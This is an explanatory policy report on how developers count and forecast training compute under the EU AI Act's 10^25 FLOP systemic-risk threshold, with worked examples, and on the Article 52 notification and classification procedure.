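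Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once developers had no other way to improve their models.

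Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because developers split text into fragments in different ways and longer fragments are harder to predict. Two equally good models can therefore have different perplexities. The choice of test text also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but agrees that comparisons across companies are hard. An outside body could reduce the problem by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character instead of per fragment. It would need access to each developer's unreleased base models.

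### Keeping a rule current without surprising developers

A developer planning a large training run reserves chips, hires staff and schedules tests months ahead, so it needs to know which rules will apply when training ends. A regulator wants the rule to keep up with the technology, which may have changed by then. The options for revising a threshold differ in how much of the uncertainty falls on the developer and how much on the regulator.

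| Trigger | When a developer can tell whether it is covered | What makes the rule go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Before training, from its own plans | Larger training budgets and better algorithms |
| Threshold relative to the largest model | Only for the current period, and only if it knows the largest model's compute | Better algorithms |
| Capability test | Late in training or afterwards | Models reaching the top scores |
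| Company spending | From its annual accounts and budget | Inflation and cheaper routes to the same abilities |
| Perplexity | Roughly before training, from scaling laws | Progress in reinforcement learning and longer answers |

Updating a threshold every three months would suit the regulator better than the developer, because the threshold could change during a four-month training run. The regulator could solve this by announcing each change a year ahead and applying the old threshold to runs that had already started. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a threshold left unchanged for a year would exempt models that matched the previous year's frontier with a sixth of the compute.

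The Commission could raise the EU threshold at short notice but would need to give much more warning before lowering it, because a lower threshold can impose new duties on a model halfway through training. Raising the threshold removes duties, so a developer that had planned to comply loses little beyond the money it has already spent on compliance.

Combining a compute threshold with a test of developer size eases some of the conflict. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies only to large developers, so it would not burden a start-up that trained one model above it. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because more of its models would come under the rules (IT之家). A large developer can work out both its size and its planned compute before a run begins. The lower threshold also leaves more room for algorithms to improve before it starts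 missing leading models. The combination still misses small companies with dangerous models. The EU can designate such models individually, which keeps the rules current but gives the developer little warning.

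## How developers count and forecast training compute

To know whether a model will cross a compute threshold, a developer has to decide which work to count. Besides the main training run, other models may have generated some of the training data, and reinforcement learning may add a lot more compute later. The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines has rules for what to count and offers two formulas, one based on the model and its data and the other on the chips. Developers may use any method, provided they document their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result.

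### Counting from the model and its data

For a typical large language model, the Commission approximates training compute as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token, as Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Running the token through the model to get a prediction, called a forward pass, takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. A finished model generating text needs only the forward pass, so it uses about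 two operations per parameter per token.

D counts a token each time the model processes it. One of the Commission's example models has 2.6 billion parameters and processed the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. A smaller model can take more compute than a larger one if it trains on enough data. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens took about 70% more compute than one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

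The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The annex defines P as the total number of parameters, but Erben and colleagues count only the active ones for these models. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token, using the total would overstate its compute tenfold.

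The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of each training passage. This makes little difference unless most of the training uses passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

### Counting from the chips

The second formula needs no information about the model's design:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

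In one of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10^12 operations) per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives a total of about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to estimate. Erben and colleagues say it is usually 20% to 60% for language models. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Some monitoring software reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip is doing less than half the arithmetic it could. A developer that used this figure for U could arrive at more than twice the true amount of compute.

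A chip's peak speed is roughly twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both equally. At the same utilisation, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore reaches the threshold in about half the time. Equal counting makes sense for a measure of model ability because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision.

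The two formulas check each other independently only if utilisation (U) comes from measurements on the chips themselves. Engineers often work out U from the number of tokens the model processes per second, using the rule of six operations per parameter. The hardware formula then gives exactly 6 × P × D again.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which developers had published enough information, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean. (An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean, but for two estimates 40% apart the two means differ by less than 2%.) The Commission did not adopt the proposal for two estimates and accepts a single one.

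### What goes into the EU total

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, the term means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a developer must use the cumulative total, which covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
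|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something | No |
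| Training a larger model for use in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's attempts | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell that data apart from other text on the internet. For private synthetic data, the Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the best 10.

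Compute used in a failed experiment in generating data doesn't count if the developer throws away the results. But failed experiments could be hard to distinguish from discarded samples. Suppose a company generates ten large batches with slightly different instructions and uses only the best one. It could describe the other nine as failed experiments, or the whole exercise as data selection. The second description seems closer to the Commission's example, but the first gives a much lower compute total.

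Merging models that share a base raises the question of whether to count the base's compute more than once. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, uses another 10^24 to train each of two specialised versions and then averages their weights. Counting the base once gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting it for each version gives 1.4 × 10^25. The annex does not address shared bases. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, which is the sensible reading because the company performed those operations only once.

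The Commission's list omits some newer uses of compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, gives the example of developers using models to grade and filter training data. A model with 7 billion parameters would use 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to read and filter 100 trillion tokens. The Commission's general rule suggests that this compute counts, because better data improve the model being trained. Erben and colleagues would normally exclude data preparation.

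Reinforcement learning shows why the choice between the two senses matters. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. A count limited to parameter updates might miss more than 99% of that compute. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but language models also generate many attempts during reinforcement learning, and the compute used to generate them belongs in the cumulative total.

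### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to train a dense language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It will select some of those tokens from 2.5 trillion that a private, dense model with 400 billion parameters will generate. The company also plans to use 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, mostly for reinforcement learning.

| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
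|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 2.5 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Post-training | From the company's plan | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |

The model will cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but pre-training accounts for less than 60% of its total training compute. A company that counted only pre-training would think the model was well below the threshold.

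The rule on discarded samples also affects the total. If the company keeps 1 trillion of the 2.5 trillion synthetic tokens and counts only those, its total falls to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If it makes the synthetic data public, it can leave out the compute used to generate it, which lowers the total to 8.8 × 10^24. Publishing the data could therefore remove the presumption of systemic risk even though the model is the same.

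The same model can also have different compute totals under different rules. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out reusable synthetic data, which would again bring the total to 8.8 × 10^24, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the things to count. California's law covers the original run and later changes to the model but does not mention synthetic data. A developer close to a threshold in both the EU and California may need to keep two totals.

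The company can use its chip records to check the pre-training figure. A cluster of 16,384 H100s running at 40% utilisation performs about 5.6 × 10^23 operations a day. At that rate, pre-training should take about 11 days, and the cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^26 in about 179.

Now suppose the run takes 15 days, with utilisation measured on the chips at 40%. The hardware formula then gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third more than expected. The chips may have deleted intermediate results to save memory and recalculated them when needed. If they did this throughout, they performed one extra forward pass for each token, raising the operations per parameter from six to eight. That would account for the whole gap, and the company could subtract the extra work. If the chips did not recalculate anything, the company would need another explanation, such as unrecorded training.

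### The 30% error margin

The true total must be within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement. For the company above, that range is about 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

The 30% margin sets how accurate an estimate has to be. Developers cannot subtract it before comparing the total with the threshold. The company's best estimate is above 10^25, so it has to notify the Commission even though the true figure may be lower.

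An estimate slightly below the threshold is harder to handle because the true total could be above it. If the company expected 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The European Commission tells these developers to keep monitoring their compute. It also expects them to notify it when they can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", which may be true for some estimates in this range. A careful developer would start watching closely once its estimate passed about 7.7 × 10^24, because the upper limit of any higher estimate is above the threshold.

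The margin is generous for someone with complete records, but may be tight for an early forecast. Developers often lack information about other companies' models. Microsoft's phi-4 is a small model trained largely on synthetic data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. A company that buys text through an API can count the tokens it receives, but it can't see the other company's chips and may not know how many parameters the model has. It has to estimate the missing figure and explain its method.

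### Distillation and reward models

In distillation, the developer of the smaller "student" model doesn't count the compute used to train the larger "teacher". The annex has no specific rule for the compute the teacher uses to produce its outputs, but the Commission's general rule seems to include it, and Erben and colleagues would count it.

If the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example provided a student model with predictions for all 15 trillion training tokens, its forward passes would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting them would put the student over the threshold even without the compute for its own training.

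Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, takes the view that the original model's compute counts towards that of a distilled or quantised model. This makes sense for a quantised copy, because the Commission treats changes by the same provider as part of the same model. It is less convincing for a student model with its own large pre-training run, because that run seems to start a new lifecycle and the annex expressly excludes the teacher's training.

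Epoch AI objects to leaving a teacher model's training compute out of the student's count, because much of what the student can do comes from the teacher. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling its much larger Behemoth model. Epoch AI makes a similar point about reward models. OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the compute used to train such models does not count.

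If all of this were included, a developer that distilled ten students from one teacher would have to count the teacher's training ten times, and a very small student could exceed the threshold because of its teacher's size. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably say how much an auxiliary model's compute contributes to the main model's ability. The Commission's exclusion is easier to apply, but under it, two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability.

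### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it checks whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so companies that modify large models would reach a fixed threshold more easily.

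For the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example, the limit would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 8.6 trillion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use about a ten-thousandth of that compute. In its FAQ, the European Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed in 2025 that no existing modification was large enough to bring a company under the rules for systemic risk.

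If the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

A company that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

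The rule depends on who made the change, which is not always clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. The Commission considers who controls the weights. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, in a later set of answers, also considers who controls the resulting system. A customer that supplies the examples but never has access to the weights may therefore not be the one modifying the model.

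Some large changes in ability take much less than a third of the original compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably needed less than 10% extra compute to turn GPT-4o into o1, but the score on hard mathematics problems rose from 50% to 95%. If another company had made a similar improvement to an open-weight model, it would have stayed well below the one-third limit. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the limit is only indicative.

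The one-third rule can also leave no one responsible for reporting a model above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company doesn't become a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. The first developer isn't responsible either, because it did not make the change. The Commission would probably have to find the model and designate it, or show that the modification was significant for some other reason.

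### The industry's seven principles

Developers had their own recommendations for counting compute before the Commission published its guidelines. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set out seven principles in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Most match the EU's rules.

| Frontier Model Forum principle | The Commission's approach |
|---|---|
| Count all operations equally, whatever their precision | The same |
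| Use the architecture or the hardware method, depending on the situation | The same, and developers may choose another method |
| Leave out repeated calculations that save memory | The same |
| Leave out discarded versions and branches | Similar for experiments, but discarded synthetic data can count |
| Treat separately trained models as one model only if the developer also trains them together | Merged weights count even without further training |
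| Allow approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Allow an overall error of up to 30% |
| If several variants of a base model cross a threshold, report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months | Treat a provider's later versions as the same model, with no fixed reporting period |

Under the fifth principle, developers should not add together the training compute of models that only work side by side. A developer that trains a chat model and a safety filter separately should count their compute separately, even if both belong to the same product. The Commission's rule on merging is consistent with this, because merging produces a single new set of weights.

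The Forum's 5% covers small operations that a developer knowingly leaves out, while the Commission's 30% covers all sources of error, so a developer could follow both.

The last principle exposes a gap in the Commission's guidelines, which do not specify whether to count versions of a model together or separately. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then makes three versions, for coding, chat and science, with another 10^24 each. Each version took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, including the base, but the base and all three versions together took 1.1 × 10^25. If the Commission treats them all as one model, it might conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. Counting each version separately seems fairer, because the compute used for the coding version did not contribute to the science version.

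The first principle, equal counting, may also cause problems. Some experimental designs, such as BitNet, replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Based on energy use, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could fall to about 0.16 for such a model, so a run that would normally count as 10^26 FLOP would count as only 2.7 × 10^24. But energy use is not the same as the number of operations, and the Commission's rule counts simpler operations in full, so a developer would need a different argument for such a large reduction.

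### From reserving chips to the final count

Developers learn in stages how much compute a model will take. Erben and colleagues describe a typical sequence, based on limited public information and informal conversations with people at AI companies. The developer begins planning infrastructure three to twelve months before training, chooses the architecture one to three months before, and runs small-scale experiments two to six weeks before. It commits resources to the final plan in the last two weeks.

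For the company in the worked example, the forecast might develop like this:

| Time | What the company decides or learns | Compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months before training | It reserves 16,384 chips for 60 days | Up to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
| Two months before | It settles on 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 for pre-training |
| Four weeks before | Small experiments persuade it to use synthetic data, and it sets the post-training budget | 1.08 × 10^25 |
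| During pre-training | It adds another trillion tokens of ordinary text | 1.12 × 10^25 |
| After post-training | Reinforcement learning has taken 6 × 10^23 more than planned | 1.18 × 10^25 |

The chip reservation shows that the company could cross the threshold, but it might use much of that capacity for experiments or other models. The estimate made two months before training would mislead anyone who took it for the cumulative total, because it does not yet include synthetic data or post-training. Four weeks before training, the company expects to cross the threshold, and the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins.

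The European Commission asks developers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run, but it does not otherwise ask for a particular planning sequence. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep comparing it with actual and expected compute use. The developer should recalculate if the data or the reinforcement learning plan changes.

Delays alone should not change total training compute, because if chips run more slowly than expected, the same training takes longer but needs the same number of operations. According to Erben and colleagues, chips failed about every three hours during Llama 3 training, but this reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%. A developer that uses the hardware formula has to update both the time and the utilisation, since changing only the time would overstate the compute used in a slow run.

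The Commission tells developers to monitor cumulative compute throughout a model's lifecycle, including after release. Suppose a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month on updates. The total reaches the 10^25 threshold after five months and passes it in the sixth. The legal basis for counting these updates is somewhat uncertain, because the AI Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to work done "prior to deployment". One way to reconcile the recital with the Commission's instruction is to treat each update as work done before the next version is deployed.

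Continuous training would make this harder, because there may be no single moment when the developer commits to a large run. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer notify once it adopts a training plan it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

The same forecasts could be useful outside the company. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that developers should share the expected compute and the start and end dates before a frontier run, either publicly or with trusted partners such as their home governments. A forecast is more useful if it states which parts of the work it includes. Otherwise a government could mistake 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training for the whole project's compute.

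### What developers have published

Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives outsiders enough information to reproduce most of the compute count for its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also cite a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which accounts for the length of the texts. The two counts differ by only about 6% because roughly 95% of the training used passages of about 8,000 tokens and 5% used passages of 131,000.

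The compute used for Llama's post-training is less certain. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the pre-training compute, based on the number of training steps and a guess at the amount of data in each. They note that Meta's paper lacks complete information about the training data and specific training timelines. The paper is a good example of the technical records a regulator might ask for, but Meta did not write it to show compliance with the EU's counting rules.

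The Llama figure would be a poor guide to post-training in newer models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek spent around 20% of R1's compute on post-training. In the worked example, post-training compute equals 40% of pre-training compute, and a company that assumed Llama's 1% would have missed nearly all of it.

Some post-training still takes very little compute. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, published the full training recipe for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama. One of the last steps taught the model which answers people prefer, using pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues calculate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original Llama model. The step raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

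Published totals are not always comparable with the EU threshold. Epoch AI's own estimates include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation. Some models just below 10^25 FLOP in its database may therefore exceed the threshold under the Commission's rules, and its list of 33 models may be too short. A regulator would need to know whether Anthropic's 10^26 figure for its 2026 Claude models includes private synthetic data generation before comparing it with the EU's cumulative total.

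## Notifying the European Commission and contesting the classification

Four weeks before training, the company in the worked example estimates that its 70-billion-parameter model will take about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the company must notify the European Commission. It can argue at the same time that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure, and the Commission's guidelines add the details. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* shows that the EU's 2026 amendments left the procedure unchanged.

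### The two-week deadline

The company must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. A company that has finished its estimate should therefore not wait the full two weeks without a reason. Here the notice is due at least two weeks before training starts.

The deadline is less clear for a company with a borderline estimate. Under Article 52, the two weeks start when the company knows that the model will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they start earlier, when the company can reasonably foresee that a crossing is likely. A company that expected 9 × 10^24 FLOP and ended up with 1.1 × 10^25 could argue that it did not know until late in training. A court might agree, since the guidelines bind neither providers nor courts. Notifying early is still safer, because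 failing to notify can lead to a fine, and the notice is short.

The European Commission's general FAQ describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". If a company decides to release a model in the EU only after training it, the two weeks presumably start when it makes that decision, but neither the Act nor the guidelines cover this case. A company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its provider must send the same notification.

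A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also match the most advanced models. Article 52, read literally, requires its provider to notify the European Commission, because the duty applies to any model with such capabilities. However, the Commission has told providers that it does not expect a notification below the threshold unless the Commission has designated the model. An unusually efficient developer can therefore train a leading model without notifying the Commission.

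### What the notification contains

The company must give its compute estimate to two significant figures, so 1.08 × 10^25 becomes 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It must also describe how it made the estimate, including how it approximated anything it could not measure precisely. In this example, the description would cover the formula for pre-training, the token count for the synthetic data and the planned budget for post-training. The second significant figure suggests more precision than the estimate has, since the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

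The company does not have to say what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will protect the weights or when it plans to release the model. The AI Office therefore learns that a large model is coming but little else, unless the company contests the classification or talks to the office informally.

Providers must notify the European Commission through EU SEND, a platform it uses to receive confidential documents. A company from outside the EU can have its EU representative submit the notification. Providers also use the platform for incident reports and requests for reassessment.

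### Arguing that a model is not among the most advanced

The company may argue in its notification that the model should "exceptionally" stay out of the systemic-risk class, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission will check whether the arguments are well supported and "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising some doubt would probably not be enough.

A provider's main argument against the classification is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, the Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level to rise as models improve, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 might not meet it in 2026.

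The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. The company's model, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is barely above it. Contesting the classification would be much harder for a model like Grok-3, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. But low compute does not prove that a model is less capable, since Anthropic says it trained some leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the Commission will also look at other evidence, especially benchmark results.

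Before training, those results can only be forecasts. The company could train a series of small models, measure their scores, extend the curve to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and compare the result with the scores of leading models. The Commission strongly advises providers to add anything else that affects capabilities:

- the model's architecture, number of parameters and context length (how much text it can consider at once)
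- the amount of training data and how the company selects and processes it
- the training techniques
- the types of input and output, and the tools the model will use

Contesting the classification therefore means disclosing much more than a simple notification requires, including design details that companies usually keep secret.

A provider can also argue that its model, though among the most advanced, poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed on this ground, and they rule out the most obvious one, which is to point to existing or planned safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risk and that the provider has to keep assessing and reducing it. This makes sense, because a provider could otherwise escape the duty to maintain safeguards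 by promising to have some. Safeguards still help the provider meet its duty to reduce risks.

### The difficulty of judging a model from forecasts

A forecast made four weeks before training is weak evidence of what the finished model will be able to do. Scaling curves predict average error better than particular skills, and small pre-training experiments are little help in predicting the effects of post-training. OpenAI's o1 far outscored GPT-4o in mathematics after relatively little extra training, and a forecast based only on pre-training would have missed most of that gain. The company in the example plans to use almost a quarter of its total compute for post-training.

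The choice of benchmarks also affects the comparison. If every leading model scores near the maximum on a test, a mediocre model may look almost as good as the best ones. A harder test would show the difference. A company that wants to avoid the systemic-risk duties has a reason to pick hard tests and forecast low scores, so the Commission should ask for results on tests it chooses itself.

The guidelines compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. If training and post-training take four months, newer models may have overtaken it by the time it is finished. An early comparison can therefore make the model look closer to the frontier than it will be at release.

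The Commission may consider evidence that arrives after the notification, take uncertainty into account in its decision and set conditions for a future reassessment. It could, for example, accept the company's arguments on condition that the company submits new test results after post-training. JRC (2025), from the Commission's research centre, lists six expert reports on how to classify models, including one that proposes a framework for categorising general-purpose models.

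Another option is to wait for actual test results, since neither the Act nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's decision. In the example, the model should reach 10^25 FLOP about two-thirds of the way through post-training. By then the company has a working model to test, and the stricter duties have only just begun, so waiting is a small burden. The burden is greater for a company whose model crosses the threshold early in pre-training, because its duties begin long before it has a finished model to test.

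### The Commission's decision

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision and let it respond. The provider also has a right to see the Commission's file, subject to confidentiality, and the Commission must give reasons for its final decision. The guidelines set no deadline for the provider's response. The EU's implementing act on evaluations and fines guarantees providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, but its stated scope does not include disputes about classification.

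Once a model crosses the threshold, its provider must meet the systemic-risk duties, even if the Commission has not yet decided on the provider's arguments against the classification. Without this rule, a company could delay these duties for months by submitting a weak argument.

If the Commission rejects the company's arguments, it confirms that the model has belonged to the systemic-risk class since it crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the company. For example, if a model crosses the threshold on 1 March and the Commission informs the company on 1 June that it accepts the arguments, the company has the duties for those three months, and the Commission could in principle fine it for ignoring them. If the Commission accepted the arguments before the model crossed the threshold, the duties would presumably never begin, so a company gains most from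 an early decision, even though the evidence is weakest then.

Acceptance can also be temporary. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that they will. For example, suppose the Commission relied on a forecast that the model would score 60% on a difficult coding test, and extra reinforcement learning then raised the score to 85%. The company would probably have to notify the Commission again, and the Commission could reverse its decision. The same applies if the company's original information turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

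The procedure is less helpful for models that fall behind the frontier after the Commission has classified them. Article 52 gives providers a right to request reassessment only if the Commission designated their model under the criteria in Annex XIII. Providers whose models entered the class by crossing the compute threshold have no equivalent right, though the Commission's willingness to consider new information may help some of them.

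This gap affects more companies as more models cross the threshold. The drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a text on the Future of Life Institute's site, they warned that the threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models. Raising the threshold could release many older models from these duties at once, without a separate argument about each.

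### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, or if the Commission finds that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The table compares designation with the ordinary route to this classification.

| Route into the systemic-risk class | Who starts it | When the duties begin | How the provider can contest it |
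|---|---|---|---|
| The model crosses 10^25 FLOP | The provider, by notifying | When the model crosses | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Designation after a failure to notify | The Commission | When the model crossed, even if that was months earlier | The guidelines describe no special procedure |
| Designation based on the Annex XIII criteria | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel | When the Commission informs the provider | A request for reassessment after six months |

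A company gains nothing legally by failing to notify, because its duties still apply from the date its model crosses the compute threshold, and it risks a fine. In urgent cases, the implementing act also lets the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence that a provider has broken the Act.

The Commission first has to find out about the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes several possible sources: the 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel, employees of AI companies who report suspected violations through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model and report its provider through a separate channel. Of these, employees are probably the most likely to know how much compute an unreleased model used.

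The Annex XIII criteria go beyond benchmark results and the number of business users. The Commission says a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive, so the criteria could cover a model that powers capable AI agents even if it took relatively little compute to train. The Commission can refine the criteria through delegated acts, though it made this a low priority for 2026.

A provider that wants the Commission to reconsider such a designation must wait six months and then submit "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. It could show, for example, that newer models have far surpassed its own. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

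### Cases so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. There is no reliable report of a designation or of a provider contesting its classification. One web page reports a designation in May 2026 but cites no source.

Notifications are confidential, so some providers may have notified the Commission or contested a classification without the public knowing. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's August requests included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, which suggests that the office has at least a rough idea of which providers these are.

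The transition period may explain part of the delay. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which probably covers most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. The period can also cover newer releases, because the Commission treats all of a provider's versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. A version released in late 2026 may also have until August 2027 if an earlier version was on the market in time. Outsiders may be unable to check whether a version qualifies, since the Commission acknowledges that this can depend on unpublished details of how the company trained the model.

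## Informal cooperation with the EU AI Office during training

A provider that notifies the European Commission about a large model has to report little more than a compute estimate. The AI Office hopes to learn the rest by talking to the provider during training. In its guidelines, the Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" at this stage, especially for models with systemic risk, to help providers comply and release their models on time. This cooperation is voluntary, but companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to sending the office certain documents by fixed dates, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from any provider.

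### What the AI Office asks for

The guidelines contain no agenda, timetable or list of documents for these conversations. A developer would probably want to ask about points where the rules are unclear, such as whether to count compute used to filter training data, or whether its planned evaluations are thorough enough. The office would learn what kind of model is coming and when.

The office also expects providers of models with systemic risk to report on their safety measures without being asked, whether or not they have signed the Code. It expects them to cooperate in any formal proceedings it later opens.

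In the first year of the rules, the Commission could not fine providers and depended on their goodwill. It expected any provider that was already training or planning a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025 to notify it by 16 August. It asked providers that foresaw difficulties to explain how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration for companies that had never released such a model.

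### What signatories send, and when

Signatories to the Code write two main documents under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company manages systemic risks across its models. The Model Report covers the risks of a particular model and the company's reasons for accepting them.

A company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The table applies the Code's deadlines to the 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example, assuming the company notifies the Commission two weeks before training and releases the model 16 weeks after training starts.

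| Time | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before training | Notifies the Commission |
| During training | Runs quick evaluations at points it has chosen in advance |
| End of week 2 | Finishes its framework, then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment |
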